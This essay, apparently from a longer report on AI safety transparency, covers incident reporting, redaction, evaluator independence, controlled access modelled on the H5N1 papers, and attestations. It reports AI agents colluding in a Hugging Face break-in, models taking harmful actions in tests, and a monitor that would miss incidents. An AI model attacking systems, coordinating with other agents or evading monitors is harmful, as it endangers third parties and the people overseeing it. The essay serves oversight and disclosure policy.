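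Anthropic now says it should have avoided such strong claims about what its models believed, and that it had been trying to publish quickly. The Forum had warned about this problem in May, saying that deadlines that assume a finished investigation produce premature and unreliable reports. A first report should give the facts and mark the cause as provisional. Discussing METR's call for independent investigations, The Decoder similarly notes that narrower early ones could provide basic facts sooner. SB 53 partly allows for this by initially requiring only a short statement. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report, but the law would be more useful if it required one whenever the stated cause turned out to be wrong.

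A company can usually explain a cause well enough to help others without revealing a method. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. OpenAI concluded that models facing apparently impossible tasks had turned to increasingly risky strategies. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, which is much more useful than a general instruction to check the configuration.

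### Rates that depend on the denominator

An incident count is hard to interpret without knowing how many chances there were for an incident. Anthropic first reported six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. It later found a seventh and widened its search to 481 million records, or one harmful run in about 69 million records. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold because Anthropic had added a huge number of records from work that mostly gave a model little opportunity to attack anyone, not because the models had become safer.

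Neither rate shows how a model behaves when it has the opportunity. A rate that did would count only runs in which the model had a live connection and could reach a real target. The July announcement didn't include the number of the 141,006 runs that qualified. If only 600 did, the rate would be one in 100.

Anthropic came closer to this measure by recreating a faulty test in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, which may not carry over to the real internet. Even so, a regulator deciding whether to allow such tests should give them more weight than the figure of one in 23,500.

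The same problem affects the figures on the Hugging Face break-in. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that communicated joined the attack, or 58%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents was about 3.5% if there were 20,000, and less than 1% if there were 90,000. The share of all agents indicates how often an agent ends up in an attack, while the 58% indicates how readily agents join once they are in contact with each other. A report should give both percentages and the number of agents each is based on.

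### Failures that are still open

Process failures aren't always safe to disclose. An attacker learns very little from a report that a monitor was off until July, but if the report says the monitor is still off, he knows when to act. Even disclosing a skipped test can create an attention hazard. If a company admits that it never tested a released model's safeguards in a particular field, people who want to misuse the model will know where to start.

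As with other repairable software flaws, a company can give the details only to those who can help, while telling the public when it expects to finish the repair. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in its test environment to the software's developer, and later helped the developer check the repairs. It didn't publish its technical account until 26 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had found several configuration errors in its test environments and was still working on them. It said that none had led to a break-in elsewhere, but didn't say where the errors were.

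Companies also have an incentive to wait until they can announce the repair along with the failure. Suppose a company discovers 20 failures in a year, corrects 15 and discloses only those. It will appear to correct everything it finds, although a quarter of its known failures remain. The public first heard of OpenAI's missed warnings after the company had made many of its changes. Anthropic has disclosed some unfinished problems, including a new kind of monitor that would have missed the company's most serious incident.

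Self-reporting also depends on a company noticing its failures, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to report an incident it never discovers. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed a January incident that it didn't find until August.

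Anthropic has promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. A fixed schedule would make it harder for the company to withhold failures until it had corrected them. Each report could give the number of uncorrected failures and how long the oldest had been open, so that readers could see whether the company was falling behind on fixing them without attackers learning what they were.

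## Redacting and rewriting documents

Companies record much of what they know about dangerous models in internal documents that mix findings with methods. Before the public can read such a document, someone has to either redact it (remove or generalise passages and leave the gaps visible) or write a new version.

Suppose a company tests whether an AI model can break into a simulated museum. Its internal report reads: "On 4 March the model opened the vault in 12 of 40 attempts by reading the caretaker's calendar." An editor who wants to keep part of that sentence secret can use five operations.

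| Operation | Published version |
|---|---|
| Delete | On 4 March the model opened the vault in 12 of 40 attempts by (method removed for public safety). |
| Generalise | On 4 March the model opened the vault in 12 of 40 attempts by using information that staff had left within its reach (method generalised). |
| Replace with a range | The model opened the vault in 25% to 50% of attempts. |
| Aggregate | Across six simulated break-ins, the model succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts. |
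| Delay | The model opened the vault in 12 of 40 attempts. We will publish the method on 1 September, after the museum has changed its calendar settings. |

Deletion is the easiest to check, because readers can see where something is missing. But the surrounding text can reveal what was deleted. If the same report thanks the caretaker for sharing his calendar, a careful reader can fill the gap. The exact length of a blacked-out name can also narrow down the candidates, so an approximate length is safer.

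Generalising keeps more of the sentence's value, because a museum that reads the general version can check what its own staff leave lying around. But an editor can generalise too far. The phrase "by using available resources" would be true of almost any break-in, so it would help nobody.

Reporting a range keeps the precise number private, but it can hide whether the result crossed a threshold that matters to a regulator. If the company has to add safeguards once the model succeeds in 40% of attempts, readers can't tell from "25% to 50%" whether safeguards were required. A range of "25% to 39%" would show that they weren't. The company should choose its ranges before it sees the results.

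Aggregation can hide an alarming result. The 75 successes might include 38 out of 40 on one task, which readers couldn't tell from the overall rate of 31%. Aggregation can also fail to keep a withheld figure secret. If next month's report gives a total of 63 successes in 200 attempts for the other five break-ins, anyone can subtract those figures from the combined total and recover the 12 out of 40.

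Delaying publication makes sense when someone can fix the danger. A promise to publish "when it is safe" commits the company to very little, so the notice should include a date, even if the company only reconsiders its decision on that date.

### Writing for release

American intelligence agencies often have to warn people who aren't cleared to read the full report. Under Intelligence Community Directive 209, they write tearline versions, which give the substance of a more secret report without revealing its sources or methods. The name comes from a line that separates the releasable text from the rest, so that someone could tear it off and pass it on.

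A tearline version of the museum report might read: "Our newest model can get into some protected rooms by exploiting carelessly stored staff information. It succeeded in about three attempts in ten, and last year's model never did. Museums should check what their staff keep on shared systems." This is more useful than any of the redacted sentences because it adds a comparison and advice that weren't in the original. Someone writing for release can start from what readers have to decide and add what they need, while a redactor can only remove text.

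The disadvantage of rewriting is that the new text has no visible gaps, so readers can't see that anything is missing, let alone how much. They also can't tell whether the writer softened the findings. A company can fix most of this by briefly listing the kinds of information that appear only in the full version, and by asking someone who has read both versions to confirm that the two are consistent.

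Drug companies don't disclose how they synthesise a drug, but they do publish trial protocols, adverse events and statistical analysis plans. Navaie (2026) uses this comparison in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* to argue that AI researchers can be open about their evidence without being open about the capability itself.

Writers can also disclose a change that leaves no visible gap in the text. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI checked the review before publication. In describing how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear criteria about risk thresholds, the review had mentioned differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and added a note explaining what it had removed and why, and stating that its conclusions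 were the same.

The note is only a few sentences long, but readers can learn from it that the draft and the final paper differed on a point relevant to METR's recommendation, that OpenAI's reason was confidentiality, and that nobody claimed the passage was dangerous.

### What the law lets companies remove

California's SB 53 allows developers to redact the safety documents they must publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted text for five years.

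A good notice under this requirement would describe each redaction separately, as in "We removed two paragraphs that describe how testers got past a safeguard, because the weakness is still open." A single sentence covering every redaction, such as "We have removed some sensitive information to protect safety and trade secrets," is too vague for anyone to dispute. An attacker could learn slightly more from the specific notice, which is why the law makes an exception for descriptions that would themselves cause the harm.

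Keeping the original lets an investigator compare the two versions later. But the redaction rule doesn't give anyone a right to read the full text, so until then only the company judges its redactions. Separately, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

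The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This limits what a company can delete. Suppose a report reads, "The model failed four of our five tests of dangerous ability, and passed the fifth easily." If the company deleted everything after the comma, the remaining text would be accurate but would give readers a false impression of the risk. Marking the deletion would make it much less misleading.

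Companies can easily avoid the duty to explain a redaction, though, because SB 53 only requires summaries of risk assessments for each new model. If a company leaves a finding out of the summary, it has nothing to redact or explain. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Both sets of rules would be stronger if companies had to list the subjects their summaries leave out.

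### Navaie's proposal for reviewing redactions

Under SB 53, a company can redact a passage without outside approval. Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposes a procedure in which named people must approve each restriction and give their reasons. The procedure starts with four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, evaluation methods, overall results, a summary of the main uncertainties, and data where the law allows |
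| L1: public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to someone's capabilities, plus a logged reason |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, given to vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result |
| L3: delayed release | The fact that something is missing and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

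A single report could use several of these levels at once. For example, the museum company could publish its success rate, black out the calendar, show the full text to two outside testers and promise to release the rest in September.

To restrict anything, a review committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts. For the museum report, it might look like this:

1. Who could misuse the information, how, and at what scale: burglars with an ordinary AI model could try the calendar trick on any museum with similar settings.
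2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do: quite plausible, with losses of property but little danger to life.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk: deleting the method would remove most of it.
4. Which level applies: public with redactions.
5. When the committee will reconsider: on 1 September, or earlier if museums change their settings.

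If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. This partly answers the complaint that hazards are easy to invoke.

The committee consists of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. A company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer when it claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If the claim would justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on people.

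A public log would list the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering it, the categories of missing material and the names of the people who signed. Anyone could object that a restriction was too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the date had passed. A new committee would then review the decision, and at least half its members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

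The form works well for dangerous information but badly for trade secrets. Its first two parts concern misuse and harm, so a company that only wants to keep a technique from its rivals can't fill them in honestly. Navaie intends the four levels to cover commercial confidentiality too, but the procedure has no separate test for it. A company might be tempted to describe a commercial worry as a public danger. A second form could have the company state which competitor would benefit, how much, and whether a regulator could see the material instead.

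Publishing the reviewers' names gives them a reason not to approve bad restrictions, because their reputations are at stake. But they may suffer more for releasing something dangerous than for withholding something harmless, which would push them towards secrecy.

The procedure has not been tested as a whole, though a test is planned. Navaie audited eight papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), but the audit tested only a scoring system for research practices. Agreement between raters was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The procedure would also demand a lot from researchers. In a separate pilot, Navaie alone scored ten papers. Only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent check of its central claim.

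### What readers infer from a gap

Economists have studied what people should conclude when someone withholds information they could share. Suppose companies grade the safety of their models from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all five grades are equally common, and a company can hide its grade but can't lie about it. If every company kept quiet, readers would assume the average grade, 3, so a company with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then work out that the companies still keeping quiet average 2, so those with a 3 would publish as well. The average for the rest would drop to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only companies with a 1 would still keep quiet, and readers could infer their grade from that.

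Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981. It depends on readers knowing that the company has a result, and on publication costing nothing. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when publication has a cost. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs a company as much as losing c points in readers' eyes. If every company below some score t keeps quiet, those companies average t/2. A company with a score of exactly t does equally well either way when

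t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points would, companies that score below 20 keep quiet, and readers should assume a score of 10 when a company publishes nothing. If it hurts as much as losing 30 points, companies below 60 keep quiet, and readers should assume 30. Silence is less alarming when publishing does more harm to the company, because more companies with respectable results keep quiet too.

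Real readers seem to be less suspicious than this. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory with a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and then the other player guessed it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate. First players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. The guessers didn't allow for this enough, so when they heard nothing they guessed too high on average.

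The experiment may exaggerate how much a company gains from silence, because nobody in the game can point out what is missing, whereas journalists and rival experts often do so when a company publishes a report. But many readers of a safety report are busy and read it once, and they probably resemble the guessers more than the readers in the theory. This is a good argument for making companies mark what they leave out, as SB 53 does, rather than relying on readers to notice.

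The theory needs adjusting when publication can endanger the public. Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs every company the same amount, but a detailed report on a harmless model contains little that an attacker could use, while one on a dangerous model may contain a great deal. Companies with safe models can therefore publish detailed reports at little risk, so silence again suggests danger, for the same reason that thin reports did in the earlier example.

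A company can usually publish a result without the method, so readers should not worry much about a missing method if the company explains the omission, but they should be suspicious of a missing result.

Another difference is that public danger falls mostly on other people, so a company can cite it as a reason to redact even if the company itself faces little of it. Suppose 20 of 100 reports contain a hazardous detail, and ten others contain an embarrassing but harmless result. The companies remove all 20 hazardous details, and five of the ten companies with embarrassing results remove those too, citing public safety. One in five redactions then hides an embarrassment, and readers can't tell which. If outside checks deterred four of those five companies, the share would drop to one in 21. Honest companies would also benefit, because readers would have more reason to believe them.

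### Who controls an evaluator's report

A company's motives are hardest to tell apart when it edits someone else's findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators who are embedded in a company, with access to its systems, should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that these evaluators should have "editorial independence".

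In an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish their evidence as well as their findings. Under these conditions, a company could request redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety. Without a time limit, a company could keep a report from being published by prolonging its review, even if it redacted nothing.

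However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have softened. The sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of this account.

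Anthropic said that if it had worked with an evaluator before, the evaluator controlled its own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

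The companies' main worry is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. This is reasonable, because someone who spends months inside one company and then moves to another could pass on valuable techniques without copying any documents. Technology companies routinely bar contractors from sharing such information. But the worry is mostly about what evaluators might tell competitors in private, which control over a public report does little to prevent. Two other measures under discussion address this better: having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

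Companies have a stronger case for editing a report when it would reveal a secret or a weakness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw an attacker could use, but would be harder to justify for a finding that the company had broken its own rules.

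Critics reply that trade secrets and evidence about risk are often the same information. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. In METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, the account of why the company had sped up is redacted. A list of permitted grounds for redaction doesn't solve this problem, because the company can truthfully cite intellectual property while removing the most important evidence.

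Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluator Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Companies choose their evaluators and may refuse further access to one that upsets them. Anthropic's approval rule therefore applies to the evaluators probably least able to resist it, since newcomers have no record of published criticism to protect their reputations. A right to redact on listed grounds would protect Anthropic's secrets equally well.

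On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published fairly detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the terms Apollo announced for its four months inside the company.

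| Terms | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Material on five listed grounds, within a time limit | Its methods, its findings, its access and the terms |
| Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether the limits meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
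| Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo's terms come closer to the letter. OpenAI can remove the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can then tell readers that the evidence is missing and how much this matters. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, such as an employee's account of a skipped test, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know what to ask about next.

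Transluce's terms are weaker. "Other non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator could learn inside a company, so it hardly limits what OpenAI can ask to remove. The ban on results about internal-only models is a bigger problem because it applies to whole findings, however general the wording. If Transluce found that such a model regularly deceived its testers, it couldn't say even that in the public report. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can be dangerous before its release.

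OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding which models it is developing and how good they are. It could protect that interest by delaying the results until it released the model, or for a fixed period if it never did. It could also let Transluce report the behaviour without identifying the model.

The terms do include some protection. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions to that committee. It isn't accepting payment, and it calls the pilot a first step towards a broader assessment in early 2027. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the open letter in a personal capacity less than two months before Transluce announced these terms. Evaluators evidently have to choose between insisting on good conditions and getting any access at all.

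A company can also limit a report before anyone writes it, by restricting the evaluator's access to information. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo can interview. An evaluator can describe a passage it had to remove, but not a document it never knew about. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refused, but that list can cover only material Transluce knew to ask for.

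Zvi also reports objections from three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident and had recently been fired by OpenAI. They argue that the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. The three are in dispute with OpenAI, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. Zvi thinks the assessments are worth having, though the access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

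A list of redactions doesn't show every change made to a report, such as a softened sentence. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented on it, and that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators would have less reason to soften a report in order to be invited back if the law guaranteed their access and their funding came from somewhere other than the companies they examine.

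## Letting vetted people see or check what was withheld

Controlled access means giving withheld material only to vetted recipients under agreed terms. OpenAI's embedded assessors get access this way, and each negotiated terms with the company. Arranging access for a scattered group who all need the same dangerous details is much harder, as the US government found when it tried to do so for two papers on bird flu.

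### The bird flu papers of 2011

By late 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Nobody had known whether the virus could do this, so the finding was a valuable warning to health authorities. But the methods could also have helped someone make a dangerous virus.

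The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. All 23 members voted for redaction that December (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the researchers to explain the benefits of the work and their safety precautions. The government promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need.

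*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal authority over publication, so the plan depended on the journals and researchers. They agreed, but *Science* insisted on a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing parts to responsible scientists who asked for them.

The government never set up a working channel for sharing the withheld details. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva discussed publishing redacted papers and giving the rest to legitimate recipients. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they recognised that such a system would be difficult to set up quickly. They preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

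The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It asked about the promised channel, and officials replied they were still looking for one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The board then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further revision. Both studies appeared in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

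It isn't clear how much the missing channel contributed to the reversal, because NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives other reasons. The majority thought that nobody could soon use the revised papers to cause harm, that the data might help health authorities watch for dangerous viruses, and that other countries might resent the United States for withholding the data. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could be misused almost immediately, and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from the data.

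But Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that officials had found they "couldn't make redaction work". He said there was no good international system for sending out the details, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Both accounts may be right. Without such a system, the board had to either tell everyone or leave health authorities uninformed, which made publication more attractive. The majority and the dissenters also agreed that a way to share sensitive research selectively was critically needed, so the vote doesn't show that they had lost interest in controlled access.

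### Legal obstacles to a channel

American law makes it awkward to keep dangerous methods in a government archive. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and some patent applications, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It can't classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the government has to release unclassified material it holds to members of the public who request it, unless an exemption applies.

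However, when only the researchers hold the details, the government doesn't have to collect them to answer a request. An archive set up to protect the bird flu methods might therefore have made them easier to obtain. According to The Hastings Center's *The Ethics of Knowledge* (2013), the bioethicist David Resnik preferred full publication partly because a freedom of information request might have exposed the redacted details.

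Export controls created another problem, because published research is largely exempt from them but redacted details may not be. A scientist might need a licence before sharing the details with a foreign colleague, even one working in the United States. This would have seriously hindered research on a disease that threatened many countries.

Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that the journal's editors had decided in 2012, as a general policy, not to redact key findings or send them only to selected people. He asked who would hold the details, who would decide on access and by what criteria, and how a university that received the details could keep them confidential. He also worried that redaction would prevent other scientists from reviewing and building on the work. By 2017 no US agency had reported using voluntary redaction under the research policy the government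 adopted in March 2012.

AI companies have an easier task in some respects. A company already holds its test questions and results, can choose who sees them, and doesn't have to answer freedom of information requests. If it gives the material to a government, legislators can specifically exempt it from disclosure, as California did for its incident reports. A company that wants to use foreign reviewers still needs legal advice on export controls.

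An AI company could also prepare earlier, by choosing a keeper before it starts testing a model. The second board meeting began 100 days after the government announced its plan, which was very little time to find a keeper, write rules and settle the legal questions. The board concluded that people should deal with such problems early in the research, rather than when a paper is ready to publish.

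### Who should get access

Whoever holds the withheld details should have no stake in who gets access. A company that holds its own may turn away its critics, and a government may favour its own experts. An independent organisation could vet applicants under published rules, but it would need money and enough technical staff to understand what it was protecting.

It also needs a test for which material to restrict. In November 2012, NSABB listed four features of bird flu research that may justify restriction:

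1. The research creates a virus that could do substantial harm to people or animals.
2. The harm could happen in the near future.
3. Countermeasures are missing, ineffective or hard to obtain.
4. Someone could misuse the research with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to find.

With small changes, the same list works for a weakness in an AI model. The keeper can use the third feature to decide when to lift the restriction, for example after a repair. The board left open whether research must have all four features, and said that one very serious feature might be enough. Its 12–6 split shows that well-informed people can apply such criteria to the same document and disagree.

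The keeper then has to decide how many people can see the material. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 200, it is 87%. Bird flu was a hard case because so many influenza laboratories and health officials around the world had a plausible need for the details. For a dangerous-capability test, ten readers might be enough to check the questions and tell everyone else whether the test was sound.

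Better security lets whoever holds the withheld details share them with more people. If precautions cut each recipient's chance of leaking from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 recipients leaks falls from 87% to 18%. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes precautions that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which file. These take staff time, and the paper warns that AI companies may not have enough people with the right experience.

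Vetting can easily exclude people who would make good use of the material. Requiring a university post shuts out independent researchers, and relying on personal recommendations favours people the keeper already knows. Foreign applicants may also suspect the keeper of other motives. Piers Millett, a biosecurity expert, told the National Academies that many developing countries suspected the United States of raising concerns about dangerous research to protect its technological lead.

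A keeper of withheld material can reduce these problems by publishing its criteria and how many applicants it accepts and refuses, and by letting rejected applicants appeal to someone not involved in the first decision. It should judge each request by what the applicant plans to do with the material and whether they can protect it. Working at a famous laboratory should not get someone a dangerous method they have no particular use for, and an unknown researcher developing a defence might need it.

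### How much an evaluator can see

An evaluator with controlled access may need to examine the AI model itself as well as documents. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
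| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine it fully and train it further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

An evaluator with the lowest level of access may miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses to show it. With the highest level, she can investigate further, but she may also learn how to defeat the company's safeguards or learn valuable secrets about the model's design. The paper argues that technical precautions and contracts can probably keep these risks manageable.

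The paper also reports that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, an evaluator may not be able to fix a faulty test and run it again. The statement "independent experts tested the model" would be true after three days at AL1 or three months at AL3, so the public needs to know how much time and access the experts had.

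### What an attestation should say

Most people will never get access to withheld material, so they depend on what the people with access tell them. An attestation is a signed statement in which an independent party confirms that it saw the material and reports what it concluded. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to include one in the model report when they omit a sensitive detail, and suggests government AI safety institutes as possible reviewers.

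A developer may use this option for any detail it reasonably believes the public shouldn't see. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can list every hazard in advance, but it also lets a company move an embarrassing detail out of the public report. A lot therefore depends on what the independent party writes.

"We have reviewed the confidential material and support the company's conclusions" would tell readers almost nothing. The reviewer might have spent an hour on a summary that the company wrote for her. A useful attestation should state:

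1. What the reviewer saw, including which version of the document and how much of it.
2. What she did, such as reading the results or repeating some of the tests, and how long she had.
3. What she asked for and didn't get.
4. What she concluded about the danger, and how sure she is.
5. Whether the omissions were justified, and whether they would change a reader's conclusions.
6. Who chose and paid her, and who could edit her statement.
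7. Whether the company had asked anyone else who refused to sign.

The last item prevents a company from quietly asking several reviewers and publishing only a favourable answer. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of approving a misleading report, a company that asks five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one approval.

For the simulated museum break-in described earlier, a good attestation might read: "We spent three days with the full report and repeated ten of the 40 attempts. The company removed two paragraphs about the method, and we agree that they would help burglars. The published success rate matches the full report. We asked for the results of an earlier test and did not receive them. The company chose us and paid our costs, but could not change our conclusions. It told us that it had asked no other reviewer." This would let journalists know to ask about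 the earlier test without revealing anything about the caretaker's calendar to burglars.

SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, has published terms that cover much of this list. It discloses which versions of a model it could use, how long it had and whether it received funding. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. Developers can see the report before publication and point out confidential business information to redact, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so readers can see its findings in context.

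SecureBio's rule for withholding hazardous material is more specific than most. It withholds an item if it is on an existing list, the BioTIER refusal set, if consultation with people from universities, civil society and governments shows it to be hazardous, or both. A list that exists before the test is harder to adjust to suit an unwelcome result. Consultation is more flexible, but readers can't judge it unless they know who took part and whether anyone disagreed.

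SecureBio also promises to say whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. This protects readers from being misled by omissions, but a bare "no" may not be enough, because a redaction may remove all the evidence readers had for a conclusion without making the evaluator any less sure of it. Apollo's terms with OpenAI cover both the effect on the conclusions and the effect on the evidence available to readers.

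SecureBio also keeps some test questions from everyone outside the organisation, and doesn't give companies the solutions to its other private questions. It reports only overall scores, so that companies can't train their models on the specific tasks the models failed. If a model scores 80% on questions that have circulated and 50% on equally difficult ones that haven't, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the circulated questions leaked into the model's training.

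### When the evidence is a government secret

Reviewers with security clearance can read secret evidence that the public can't. In March 2012, NSABB's members, who had clearance, heard a classified briefing on the security risks of bird flu research. They later published their votes and reasons without revealing the briefing. Two thirds of the voters still wanted to release Fouchier's results after hearing the secret evidence, and the published reasons showed what worried the other third. Readers would not have learned of this disagreement if the board had published only its recommendation.

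Secrecy can also keep people from noticing a hazard in their own work. Holtcamp describes researchers who published a study of an unusually lethal animal virus. Neither they nor the journal's editors could see classified information about a related human disease, which might have helped them judge the risk before the experiment began.

An AI company that wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous nuclear questions may not know which questions are dangerous, because the US government can classify information about nuclear weapons, even information it doesn't own or control. A government agency can help by writing a list of risk indicators, which are general warning signs that reveal no secrets.

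The company could use the list to write invented conversations, some harmless and some suspicious, and train a filter to tell them apart. It would then give the filter to the agency, which would run it on secret examples and report back only the share of dangerous conversations the filter caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The company would never see the secret examples, and the agency wouldn't need to see any customer's conversations.

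Suppose the filter catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in a million is dangerous. In ten million conversations, the filter would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The company would therefore need people or a second system to check the alerts before it reported anyone to the police.

The company also wouldn't know what the filter had missed, which would make the filter hard to improve. The agency could describe the missed cases in general terms, but each description would reveal a little more about the secret examples. If the company submitted hundreds of slightly different filters, it could learn a good deal about the examples from the scores alone. The agency should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep some examples for a final test.

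### Fixing a hidden text with a cryptographic commitment

An attestation is less useful if nobody can tell later which document the reviewer read. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. It is a published code that lets anyone check later that the owner of a hidden text hasn't changed it.

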